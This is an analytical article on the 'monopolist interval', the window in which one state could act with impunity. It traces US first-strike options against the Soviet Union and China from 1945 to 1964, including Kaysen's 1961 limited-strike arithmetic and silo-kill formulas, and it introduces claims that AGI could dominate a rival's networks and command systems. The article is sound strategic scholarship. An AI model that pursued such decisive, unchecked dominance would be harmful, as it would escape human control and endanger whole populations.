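# The monopolist interval: how long one side could act with impunity in nuclear and AI competition

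## What the monopolist interval means and where the term comes from

The monopolist interval is the time during which one competitor can act against a rival without facing retaliation it would find unacceptable. The term comes from recent writing on the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. David Tan, a finance scholar, uses it to argue that the interval was about zero between nuclear powers, because the victim of a surprise attack could strike back, but would be close to endless for the first state to reach AGI.

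Deterrence prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. During the Cold War, according to Goldstein and Salib (2025) in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, whichever superpower attacked could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. A state has second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. To protect their missiles, states put them on submarines at sea and in hardened underground silos. When both sides have second-strike capability, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction, or MAD. A state could try to escape MAD with a counterforce strike, an attack on its rival's nuclear forces meant to remove the rival's ability to retaliate. A state has nuclear primacy if such a strike would succeed. Leaving aside other ways to retaliate, the monopolist interval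 against a nuclear-armed rival lasts as long as primacy does.

The monopolist interval is an unbroken stretch of time in which the worst damage a rival could inflict in reply is less than the attacker would find unacceptable. Let R(t) be the damage the rival could inflict at time t, and let U be the least damage the attacker would find unacceptable. The interval begins when R(t) falls below U and ends when R(t) reaches U again. Its length is zero if R(t) never falls below U, and it has no end if R(t) falls below U and stays there.

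U depends on the attacker, so two governments with identical weapons can have intervals of different lengths if one would risk losing a city and the other would not. Any pair of rivals also has two intervals, one with each side as the attacker, and these need not match. The definition concerns what a state could do, so an interval may open and close without the favoured side noticing it or acting on it.

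In a race for AI, the leader is the side that reaches a decisive capability first, and the follower reaches it later or never. The lead is the time between the two sides reaching the same level. The monopolist interval can differ from the lead because the leader still has to turn its AI into some means of disarming the rival, and a follower with backward AI may have effective missiles.

### One author, two meanings

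Both known uses of the term come from Tan, who teaches at the American University of the Middle East in Kuwait and holds an honorary post at Macquarie University in Sydney. The earlier use is in a December 2025 working paper, *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025). *The Suicide Region* models the race as a game between two states, each choosing when to deploy an AGI that may be uncontrollable and ruin both. The title refers to a range of conditions in which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it fears that the other will deploy first.

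The monopolist interval appears late in the paper, in a discussion of monitoring. If reliable monitoring confirms that the rival will remain technically unable to deploy AGI for a long time, the leader has an effective monopoly. The threat of being overtaken recedes, and the leader can go back to weighing the gains of deployment against the risk of catastrophe. Monopoly in this sense gives the leader the freedom to wait, and Tan expects it to "step off the ledge" and put safety first.

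Tan revised the paper in May 2026 and retitled it *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026). The revision keeps the phrase only in the heading "Restoration of the Monopolist Interval", above the same paragraph as before, but the monitoring measures in it are different. The first version gave hardware checks and blockchain-based monitoring as examples. The second lists monitoring of computing hardware, compulsory safety audits by independent third parties, and requirements that developers make the inner workings of their systems interpretable. The interval is not a quantity in the model, because Tan derives his results by comparing the two sides' payoffs at the moment of deployment, and this comparison does not include how long a monopoly lasts.

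The second use is further from the mathematics. It appears in *The Nuclear Fallacy*, an article published on 28 January 2026 in *The Interpreter*, the online magazine of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The institute's short biography page, *David Tan*, lists the article as his, and the acknowledgements in the revised paper mention a "policy version", presumably this article. Tan describes the interval as "the window in which one side could act with impunity". In 1960, he writes, Soviet leaders contemplating a surprise attack knew that enough American submarines and hardened silos would survive to allow immediate retaliation, so the interval was "effectively zero". This example covers only a Soviet first strike in 1960, and an American one would have faced a different arsenal.

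In Tan's account, AGI removes the second strike. A nuclear weapon needs a person to use it, while a superintelligence could itself anticipate an opponent's moves and dominate computer networks, financial markets and military command systems all at once. It could also improve itself at machine speed while sabotaging the rival's project. The loser might be locked out of its own networks before it knew the race was over. Tan therefore describes the interval in the Lowy Institute article as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser". He gives no number of years, and "near infinity" is best read as a claim that nothing would close the interval once it had opened.

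Whether the winner gains a monopolist interval depends heavily on what kind of AI it has. Tan refers to both AGI and superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and assumes that the first would quickly become the second. Definitions of superintelligence vary. In the working paper, Tan requires a system to surpass people by a wide margin in all economically relevant domains. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* sets a wider test, superiority in every cognitive field. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarising a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, refers to all strategically important domains. This last definition is the one that matters for the interval, because a system could outperform every lawyer, programmer and trader and still be no help in finding a submarine.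 Such a system would meet the economic definition but would not create an interval against a country with submarines.

The working paper and the article use the term for different periods. In the working paper, the interval covers time before anyone has deployed AGI and ends when the follower becomes able to deploy it. In the article, it runs from after the leader has deployed AGI until the follower can retaliate. Suppose that a follower is five years from AGI but keeps a dozen missile submarines at sea that the leader cannot find. The paper's interval is five years, but the article's is zero because the follower can already retaliate. Or suppose that the follower is only two months behind, but within the first month the leader's AGI permanently disables the follower's nuclear command and research. The paper's interval is then at most two months, while the article's never ends because the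 follower can never retaliate.

The two kinds of interval also have opposite effects on the race. A long interval of the first kind puts less pressure on the leader, who can then be more cautious, whereas the prospect of a long interval of the second kind makes both sides hurry because each fears the other will be the one to have it. From here on, "monopolist interval" has the article's meaning, the time during which one side can act with impunity, unless otherwise noted.

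Few other writers have taken up the monopolist interval. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, extends Tan's model by adding a broker who arranges cooperation between AI developers and charges them a fee that pays for safety research, but Kapelko borrows and tries to repair the suicide region instead. Other work describes the same worry in different terms. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough. The model behind RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* includes a related period, the time left to punish a cheating rival before AGI arrives, which shrinks as both sides come to think AGI is near. The closest concept is probably the "windows of vulnerability" in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*,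 which describe much the same stretch of time from the potential victim's side. These windows could open if AI advances faster than states can adapt their defences.

### The economics behind the word

"Monopolist", used here for a state with an undeterred military advantage, is a term from the economics of investment races, the tradition in which Tan places his model. In the classic treatment, by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985), two firms can each adopt a new technology, once and irreversibly, and the cost of adopting it falls over time. Falling costs give each firm a reason to wait, but the first to adopt can deter the second, because competition would cut the second firm's gains until they no longer justified the immediate cost. The two firms therefore try to pre-empt each other to win a temporary monopoly profit, as *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) describes.

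Each firm then has a reason to adopt slightly before the other, so the adoption date moves earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. As *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) recounts, both firms can then expect only the follower's payoff. Economists call this rent equalization.

Helen Weeds in 2002, and Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort in 2003, accounted for uncertainty in such races. They treated the chance to invest as a real option, which is a right to invest later with no obligation to do so. The option is valuable because a firm that waits may learn that the investment would have failed. In Weeds's "sleeping patent" outcome, as Tan describes it, uncertainty is so great that both competitors hold back even though each could seize the prize. But Weeds and a co-author showed in 2005 that greater uncertainty can make the leader act sooner if there is an advantage to going first and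 firms also benefit from each other's investment.

*Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014) includes an example of the interval. Two firms can enter a market at a sunk cost I. When both are in the market, profits flow at a rate X that varies randomly over time. A firm alone in the market earns M times X, where M is greater than 1. If the leader enters at time ϑ and entry becomes the follower's best choice at a later time τ, the leader earns the monopoly profit on [ϑ, τ), from its own entry up to but not including the moment the follower enters.

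The monopolist interval in the Lowy article replaces monopoly profit with impunity, and the follower's entry with its recovered ability to retaliate. The analogy is imperfect, and Tan's argument depends on the difference. In the market example, the follower chooses to enter once profits justify the cost, and the leader cannot stop it. Coming second can even have advantages. In *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019), the leader has a monopoly for a while, and the follower gets better information and lower costs. Tan's follower gets almost nothing and may never be allowed to enter. The economics gives no basis for an endless interval, so Tan's case for one has to rest on claims about what AGI can do to a rival state.

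The phrase may also have acquired its two meanings from this literature, although Tan does not make the connection. Real options, unlike financial ones, are usually non-exclusive, so a competitor can take the opportunity first. A firm with an exclusive option is a monopolist before it invests and can wait for as long as waiting is worthwhile. The leader in Tan's paper, reassured by monitoring, is in this position. The winner in his article is more like a firm that has already invested, is alone in its market, and collects the profits as a monopolist.

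### Possession, numbers and lasting dominance

Sole possession of a weapon does not by itself give a state impunity. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* estimates that the United States was the only nuclear power for roughly four years after 1945. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic bombs in those years, but it had a very large army in the middle of Europe, and an American president planning an attack had to consider how that army would respond. An interval can also outlast sole possession. TIME describes the monopoly as ending with Soviet "parity", but a first successful test gives a country neither a stock of bombs nor the means to deliver them. Until it has both, the other side may still be able to act with impunity.

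Having more weapons than the rival is a poor guide too. A state with 5,000 warheads might face one with 200. If a surprise attack would destroy 190 of the 200, and each of the remaining ten could reach a city, the larger state has no interval unless its government would accept the loss of ten cities. But a state with only 200 warheads could have an interval against an equally armed rival that kept all of its warheads at a few known airfields, because the rival might lose them all in a morning. Wealth is also a poor guide. Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite North Korea, which resists coercion although the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic weight.

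Decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a stronger condition than an open interval. It means a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. Suppose a leader discovers a flaw that lets it shut down a rival's nuclear command network, and the rival's engineers would need three weeks to restore it. The leader has a three-week interval against that rival, but may have none against a third nuclear power with different software. It would also gain little from those three weeks if it could not use them to keep the network from coming back.

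Tan's article joins the two ideas, arguing that AGI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage and that the interval would therefore be near infinite. This follows if the advantage is real, since a state that can impose its will on every rival indefinitely has nothing to fear from any of them. But an attack on networks, markets and command systems would give the winner that advantage only if it also disabled every weapon that could be fired without them, and if the loser could never rebuild.

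## How long one side could act with impunity in nuclear competition

Tan's one historical example is a Soviet surprise attack on the United States in 1960. He is right that the interval was about zero, but mostly wrong about the reason. The first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles, the *George Washington*, began its first patrol only on 15 November 1960, and the United States had no missiles in hardened silos until 1962. In 1960 it relied on bombers, and the Air Force kept about a third of them ready to take off within fifteen minutes. The Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach America, so it could not have destroyed all of those bombers on the ground.

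An American attack on the Soviet Union is the harder case. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons for about twenty years after 1945, but historians still disagree about whether it could have attacked with impunity and for how long.

The table shows the US and Soviet arsenals at four dates. The warhead totals come from *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2010* (Norris and Kristensen, 2010), and the Soviet totals are estimates. Most of the delivery figures for 1961 come from *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a secret White House memorandum.

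| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American means of reaching the Soviet Union | Soviet means of reaching the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | About 30 converted B-29 bombers | None |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | More than 1,000 B-47 bombers and some older, longer-range B-36s | Propeller bombers on one-way flights and a few early jet bombers |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 2,471 | 1,239 bombers, 79 intercontinental missiles, 80 submarine missiles | About 70 heavy bombers, perhaps 400 medium bombers, and 4 to 52 intercontinental missiles depending on the estimate |
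| 1969 | About 27,600 | About 10,500 | 1,054 intercontinental missiles, 656 submarine missiles, several hundred bombers | About 1,000 intercontinental missiles, the first modern missile submarines, about 150 heavy bombers |

Of the 22,229 American warheads in 1961, the main war plan used only 3,423.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American stock was only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg, 1983) describes how awkward these bombs were to use. Each weighed about five tons, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them, all in one unit in New Mexico. Those bombers needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet targets.

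In 1949 a US military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The United States had owned far fewer bombs a year earlier. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe and the Middle East.

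So R(t), the damage a rival could inflict in reply, was well above zero throughout the monopoly, even though no Soviet weapon could reach an American city. Western intelligence estimated that the Soviet army had 175 divisions. Many were badly under strength, but the Western forces facing them were small. American planners gave little thought to any reply except one by this army. The studies of atomic war under President Truman did not estimate the effects of a Soviet attack on the United States, as the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) points out.

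The main test of the monopoly came in Berlin. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the city's western sectors. In July the United States sent 60 B-29s to Britain. The press took them for atomic bombers, but none could carry an atomic bomb. Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody and supplied the western sectors by air. Stalin reopened the routes in May 1949. The Soviet Union had kept up the blockade for almost eleven months without having an atomic bomb of its own. The American monopoly did not get the routes reopened, though it may have restrained Stalin in other ways, since his forces never shot down the transport planes.

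Meanwhile, some people in the West were arguing for a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. In a pre-emptive strike, by contrast, the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any untrusted country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

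The argument for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. About a week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

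NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, had already given Truman two reasons against such a war. Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable, and it would probably fail, because bombing alone would not make the Kremlin give in and Soviet forces could still take most of Eurasia. The second reason weakened as the American arsenal grew.

### Superiority without a monopoly, 1949 to 1960

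If the United States ever had a long monopolist interval, it probably began after the country's nuclear monopoly ended. In 1949 the Soviet Union had about one bomb and the United States had 170. By 1954 the Americans had about 1,700 warheads and the Soviets perhaps 150. Marc Trachtenberg (1988), in *A "Wasting Asset"*, argues that American officials felt too weak to risk a general war in 1950, felt much stronger by about 1953, and knew that the advantage would not last.

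Some American leaders considered using their nuclear advantage while they had it. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in September 1953 that the United States might have to ask whether duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a planning group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, proposed considering whether to bring on a war deliberately before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war at the end of that year.

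It is hard to establish how much damage the Soviet Union could have done in reply to an American attack, partly because American analysts usually studied Soviet first strikes instead. Secret panels had been estimating the results of a nuclear war since at least 1953, and the Net Evaluation Subcommittee took over the work in 1955. According to the National Security Archive, a November 1954 study examined a hypothetical attack in 1957 by about 1,000 Soviet bombers, which would kill up to 9.6 million people in industrial areas. The crews would have had little chance of returning home. In this scenario the Soviet Union struck first, with its whole force intact. To judge whether the United States could attack with impunity, Eisenhower would have needed an estimate of how many bombers would survive an American strike on their airfields.

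The 1958 study also began with a Soviet attack, set in 1961, which involved 553 nuclear weapons and killed 50 million Americans. The American reply killed 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China within 30 days, and the subcommittee concluded that the balance of strength would still favour the United States. That balance can favour a country that has no impunity, because the balance compares the two sides' losses, while the interval depends on whether the attacker could bear its own.

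In a special study in October 1959, the subcommittee's staff warned that the goal of surviving and winning would become "questionable" by the early 1960s, once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles on land or at sea.

### The first-strike study of 1961

The Soviet Union deployed missiles more slowly than Washington expected. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviets had pulled ahead, leaving a "missile gap". The United States began launching successful photographic satellites in August 1960, and within a year or so their pictures had persuaded most officials that the United States was ahead. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Kennedy's staff, later told WGBH's television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that they had checked the evidence "inside out and upside down" and become steadily surer of it.

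Estimates of the Soviet intercontinental missile force still differed. The American Prospect (1994) cites an intelligence estimate from late 1961 of only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) puts the latest estimate in September at about 20 launch pads, and adds that General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, did not believe it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* puts the Soviet total at 20 or 30, all of unreliable design.

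That summer the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded a settlement over Berlin by December. If fighting broke out there and went badly, the American plan for general war, SIOP-62, called for using nearly the whole nuclear force. About 2,300 aircraft and missiles would deliver some 3,400 weapons against the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. Its planners expected to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. Kaysen objected that an attack on this scale would warn the Soviet Union in time to fire back, most likely at American and European cities. Official estimates put American casualties at 16 million or more.

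On 5 September 1961 he proposed looking at a much smaller strike, aimed only at the weapons that could reach the United States. He counted 88 aim points:

- 46 airfields where Soviet bombers were based;
- 26 staging airfields that the bombers would need on the way to America;
- 16 points at no more than eight missile sites.

Strikes on the staging airfields could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. Kaysen assumed that 21 of these, a third, were each close enough to another point for one bomber to hit both within about twenty minutes. That meant 41 bombers had to get through, so 55 had to be sent to allow for losing one in four on the way. They would cross the Soviet border at low altitude in many different places, to avoid radar, and the first and last bombs would fall no more than fifteen minutes apart.

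Kaysen expected the first wave to kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its forces and then tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities as long as he spared American ones. The plan depended partly on bargaining because Kaysen did not expect the strike to destroy every Soviet weapon.

Kaysen acknowledged that there might be more missile sites than anyone had found, that some bombers might be in the air or on other airfields, and that missile submarines might be at sea. If just a few megatons fell on American cities, 5 to 13 million people would die, because so many lived in New York and Chicago. Kaysen put the whole Soviet force at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons, so a strike that destroyed 99 per cent of it would still leave 10 to 20 megatons, enough to kill millions of Americans. Europe was in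 more danger still. The Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at it made up another 25 aim points, and Kaysen would either hit these in a later wave or rely on Khrushchev being too afraid of what would follow to use the missiles.

The strike might also have been too slow. According to Burr, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy later that month that the Soviets could take up to three hours to launch their missiles if crews were on routine standby and the missiles were unfuelled, but only five to ten minutes if crews were on alert and the missiles were ready. Bombing spread over fifteen minutes would work in the first case but might well fail in the second. Kaysen proposed the strike as a response to a defeat on the ground around Berlin, when Soviet crews would very likely have been on alert.

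On 19 September Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, sent Lemnitzer questions that reflected the president's concerns, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. Lemnitzer answered on 11 October that the existing plan was far better than any before it and that American forces were too vulnerable for much flexibility. In Burr's reading, this tacitly rejected Kaysen's idea and left Kennedy with the massive attack as his only nuclear option. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to use it.

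Writers differ on how seriously Kennedy considered a first strike in 1961. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, says that the administration "strongly considered" one, while Burr says Kennedy and key officials "briefly considered" it. The documents fit Burr's wording better. In the WGBH interview, Kaysen described the study as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and said that neither he nor Harry Rowen, the Pentagon official who worked on it with him, thought it should be carried out. They wanted to see what a small strike would look like, because having a plan only for a huge strike might make a huge strike more likely. Some colleagues replied that making a plan is the first step towards using it. Paul Nitze, another senior adviser, opposed limited nuclear options to defend Berlin, according to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter in a book about him.

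On 20 July 1961, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee briefed Kennedy on a surprise attack in late 1963. The parts of its report that the National Security Archive has published describe a Soviet attack that kills between 48 and 71 million Americans. The American Prospect, which published notes of the meeting before the Archive released those parts, wrongly argued that the attack was an American one, timed for a moment of overwhelming missile superiority. The notes do show Kennedy asking whether anyone had assessed what a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union.

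### From advantage to stalemate

The administration decided to make its advantage public. On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, hinted in a speech that the United States knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had. He said that an enemy move provoking American retaliation would be an act of self-destruction. Other officials hinted that the United States might use nuclear weapons first.

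Khrushchev had reason to take this seriously. By then, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the United States had based or was basing 60 shorter-range missiles in Britain, 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey. Schwarz argues that these missiles and the overall American lead made Moscow suspect that Washington found a first strike attractive. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to protect the island. Within months they would also have greatly increased the number of Soviet warheads able to hit the United States, while a proper intercontinental force was still years away.

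American superiority was still large during the Cuban crisis that October, but Kennedy did not believe it gave him impunity. *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, Coleman's transcript of a recording from 5 December 1962, records him telling his advisers that a first strike could not succeed without "an inordinate amount of damage" to the United States. Soviet missiles might be in hardened sites or on submarines, so the Americans could not be sure enough of their targets. He said that weapons that were no use for striking first were "only good for deterring", and he wondered why the country was building so many.

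The secret studies soon reached the same view. In August 1962 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee examined a hypothetical war in 1965 and found that the balance favoured the United States whichever side struck first. A year later it looked at hypothetical wars between 1964 and 1968 and concluded that neither side could escape very severe damage, even if the United States attacked first. Kennedy heard this on 12 September 1963 and called the situation a nuclear stalemate.

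### What closed the interval

Four changes made a successful first strike harder, and early warning was the cheapest. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a bomber crew with fifteen minutes' notice can take off before the missile destroys its airfield. The United States had its first missile-warning radar working in Greenland by the end of 1960. However, a government that acts on a warning may be responding to a false alarm.

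Dispersal protects bombers by giving the attacker more targets to hit. Kaysen's 41 bombers were enough only because the Soviet Union kept its bombers on so few airfields. If it had spread the same aircraft over three times as many airfields, the raid would have had to be much bigger, and Soviet radar would have been more likely to notice it.

Hardening means burying a missile under enough concrete and steel to survive anything except a close hit. A standard formula gives the chance that a working warhead destroys a silo as

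P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

where r is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo and c is the radius around the target within which half of all warheads land. Suppose that r is 0.5 km. If c is 1.5 km, as it might have been for an early missile, P is about 7 per cent. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of 100 silos, with 15 per cent of the warheads failing to work, could expect about 88 silos to survive. If c shrinks to 0.15 km, P rises above 99.9 per cent and the same attack leaves about two. Hardening was a very good defence in the 1960s, in other words, and has become a weaker one as missiles have become more accurate.

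An attacker cannot target submarines until it has found them. If each of ten submarines at sea has a 90 per cent chance of being found and sunk in time, and those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 35 per cent chance of sinking all ten. The chances may not be independent, however. Submarines of one class make much the same noise, so a navy that has learned to follow one may be able to follow the rest.

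The United States had missiles that were hard to destroy in a first strike, and radars to warn of one, several years before the Soviet Union did. Its first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960, it put its first missiles into hardened silos in 1962, and by 1967 it had 41 missile submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. Most of the early Soviet missile submarines had to surface to fire, and their missiles had short ranges. The first Soviet intercontinental missiles stood in the open, and crews had to fuel them before launch. The Soviet Union began putting some in silos in about 1963, but it didn't start deploying large numbers in separate hardened silos until 1966. Its first submarines comparable to the Polaris boats, which NATO called the Yankee class, entered service in 1967 and were patrolling off the American coast by the end of the decade. Soviet missile-warning radars followed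 in about 1970.

Kennedy therefore declared a stalemate before the Soviet Union had most of the forces that would later make its second strike secure. He needed only to believe that a few weapons would get through. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, used a much more demanding standard to decide how many weapons the United States needed to deter Moscow. From about 1964, the main yardstick for the size of the American force was "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy a set share of Soviet society. In 1965 McNamara put that share at a quarter to a third of the population and two thirds of industry. He later lowered it to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

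These figures had more to do with diminishing returns than with knowledge of what Soviet leaders feared. McNamara's analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of its industry. Doubling to 800 warheads would raise deaths to 39 per cent but industrial damage only to 77 per cent. The analysts called the range where extra weapons achieved little "the flat of the curve". Kaysen told WGBH that any threshold of unacceptable damage was somewhat arbitrary. He and the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought that about half the proposed missiles would be enough. McNamara got the larger number, in part because the Air Force was asking for many more.

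In September 1967 McNamara said publicly that neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in retaliation, and that neither could gain a first-strike capability in the foreseeable future. But the United States used assured destruction to decide what weapons to buy, not where to aim them. Its forces still targeted Soviet missiles and bombers, and its main war plan kept an option to strike first on warning of an attack.

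### Did the interval stay closed?

Some later research casts doubt on McNamara's second claim. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the United States was much better at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars had assumed. The Navy listened for submarines with networks of microphones on the seabed, and its own submarines followed Soviet ones at close range. In 1969 the USS *Lapon* trailed a Yankee-class submarine for 47 days. Long and Green also describe a large and partly successful effort in the 1980s to track mobile missile launchers by intercepting their communications, among other methods.

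If they are right, the Soviet second strike was less secure than it looked, perhaps for years at a time. Their companion article, *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), reports that Soviet leaders worried about this. But following submarines in peacetime is easier than sinking all of them at nearly the same moment. From the 1970s the Soviet Union also had submarine missiles with enough range to be fired from near its own ports, where it could protect the boats, and its later submarines were quieter. Mobile launchers proved hard to destroy in the Gulf War of 1991, when coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles without a confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Iraq had not been the main target of American intelligence in the 1980s. Still, an attacker facing the Soviet Union would have had to find nearly every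 launcher, and the present debate about AI-assisted counterforce is largely about whether a machine could do that.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the boldest claim of renewed impunity in *The End of MAD?* (2006). By their count, Russia had 39 per cent fewer long-range bombers than the Soviet Union, 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines. Most of its mobile missiles sat in known garrisons, its submarines rarely went to sea, and its early-warning network had gaps. American warheads had become far more accurate since the Cold War, and accuracy has a large effect in the formula above.

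Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russian forces at their normal peacetime readiness and found a good chance that no Russian bomber base, submarine or intercontinental missile would survive. Even when they assumed that American weapons were less accurate and less reliable, the surviving Russian force was small. China was even more vulnerable because it had only about 18 intercontinental missiles and kept them unfuelled.

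Lieber and Press did not claim that the United States intended to attack. Their critics focused on the assumption that an attack would take Russia by surprise. A single Russian submarine on patrol, or a few mobile launchers in the forest, would have been enough to destroy several American cities, and a president could not have known beforehand that none were deployed. Russia could also have reduced the risk within days by dispersing its forces, as a government would be expected to do in a crisis. It has since built new mobile missiles and submarines. The American interval in 2006, if there was one, depended on Russia not noticing the danger, and *The End of MAD?* made that less likely by describing it publicly.

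### China, 1963 to 1964

The clearest case of near impunity involved China before it had the bomb. By 1962 American officials expected China to test one soon, and the State Department was already working on a "Program to Influence World Opinion" about the test (the document appears in a Temple University list of sources). Kennedy feared a nuclear China more than most of his advisers did and was willing to consider stopping it by force. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) reconstruct what followed in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

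In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent McNamara a list of options for stopping China's nuclear programme, from diplomatic pressure to blockade and bombing. In July, Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, although his relations with Beijing were already very bad. Officials also considered covert sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan. These proposals are perhaps the nearest nuclear precedent for the sabotage of AI projects that some strategists now propose.

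Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued for leaving China alone. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power in Asia, because China would not dare to use it against a country that could destroy it. An unprovoked attack would do the United States a good deal of political harm and might bring Chinese retaliation against Taiwan or elsewhere in the region. It would also delay China's nuclear program by only a few years, since China could rebuild, and the Americans did not know where all the facilities were.

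On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China carry out its first nuclear test than attack its nuclear sites without provocation. They left open the possibility of striking the sites if war with China began for some other reason. They also decided to approach the Soviet ambassador about joint action, but he showed no more interest than Khrushchev had.

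China tested its bomb on 16 October. American intelligence had judged in August that the test would probably come after the end of the year. Analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but the fallout showed that China had used uranium. They had misunderstood which plants mattered most, so an attack on the sites they knew best might have failed to stop the test.

When China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, it had no weapon that could reach an American city, and it had no working missile that could do so until about 1980. Counting only attacks on its own territory, the United States had an open-ended interval against China before the test and about sixteen more years after it. American leaders chose not to use it because they expected to gain little and because R(t) included Taiwan.

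### How long the American interval lasted

How long the interval against the Soviet Union lasted depends mostly on U, the least damage an American president would have found unacceptable. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, set it very low, writing in 1969 that any real political leader would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one city of his own country as a catastrophic blunder. By Bundy's standard, the interval closed in the second half of the 1950s, once the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and enough bombers that some might survive. It might have lasted about ten years from 1945, though the United States lacked the force to exploit it for the first few.

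If a president had been willing to lose several million people, as Kaysen's study implied, the interval would have run to about 1962 or 1963. By McNamara's standard, the loss of a fifth of the population, it could have lasted until the Soviet Union filled its missile silos after 1966. If the Soviet occupation of Western Europe counted as unacceptable damage, as it did for most American officials, there may never have been an interval. These dates are rough and rest mainly on American estimates of Soviet forces, some of which were badly wrong. But Tan's phrase "effectively zero" fits an American first strike in 1960 only if one agrees with Bundy or counts the loss of Europe.

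No president had this range of answers at the time. In September 1961, the Soviet Union was probably as vulnerable to missile and bomber attack as it would ever be again. That month, General Power told Kennedy that the Soviets might be hiding many more missiles and asked to resume spy flights over their territory to look for them. He also advised that if general nuclear war became inevitable, the United States should strike first, after locating the key Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy did not comment on this advice and asked how long Soviet missiles took to launch.

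## The case that AGI would make the interval unlimited

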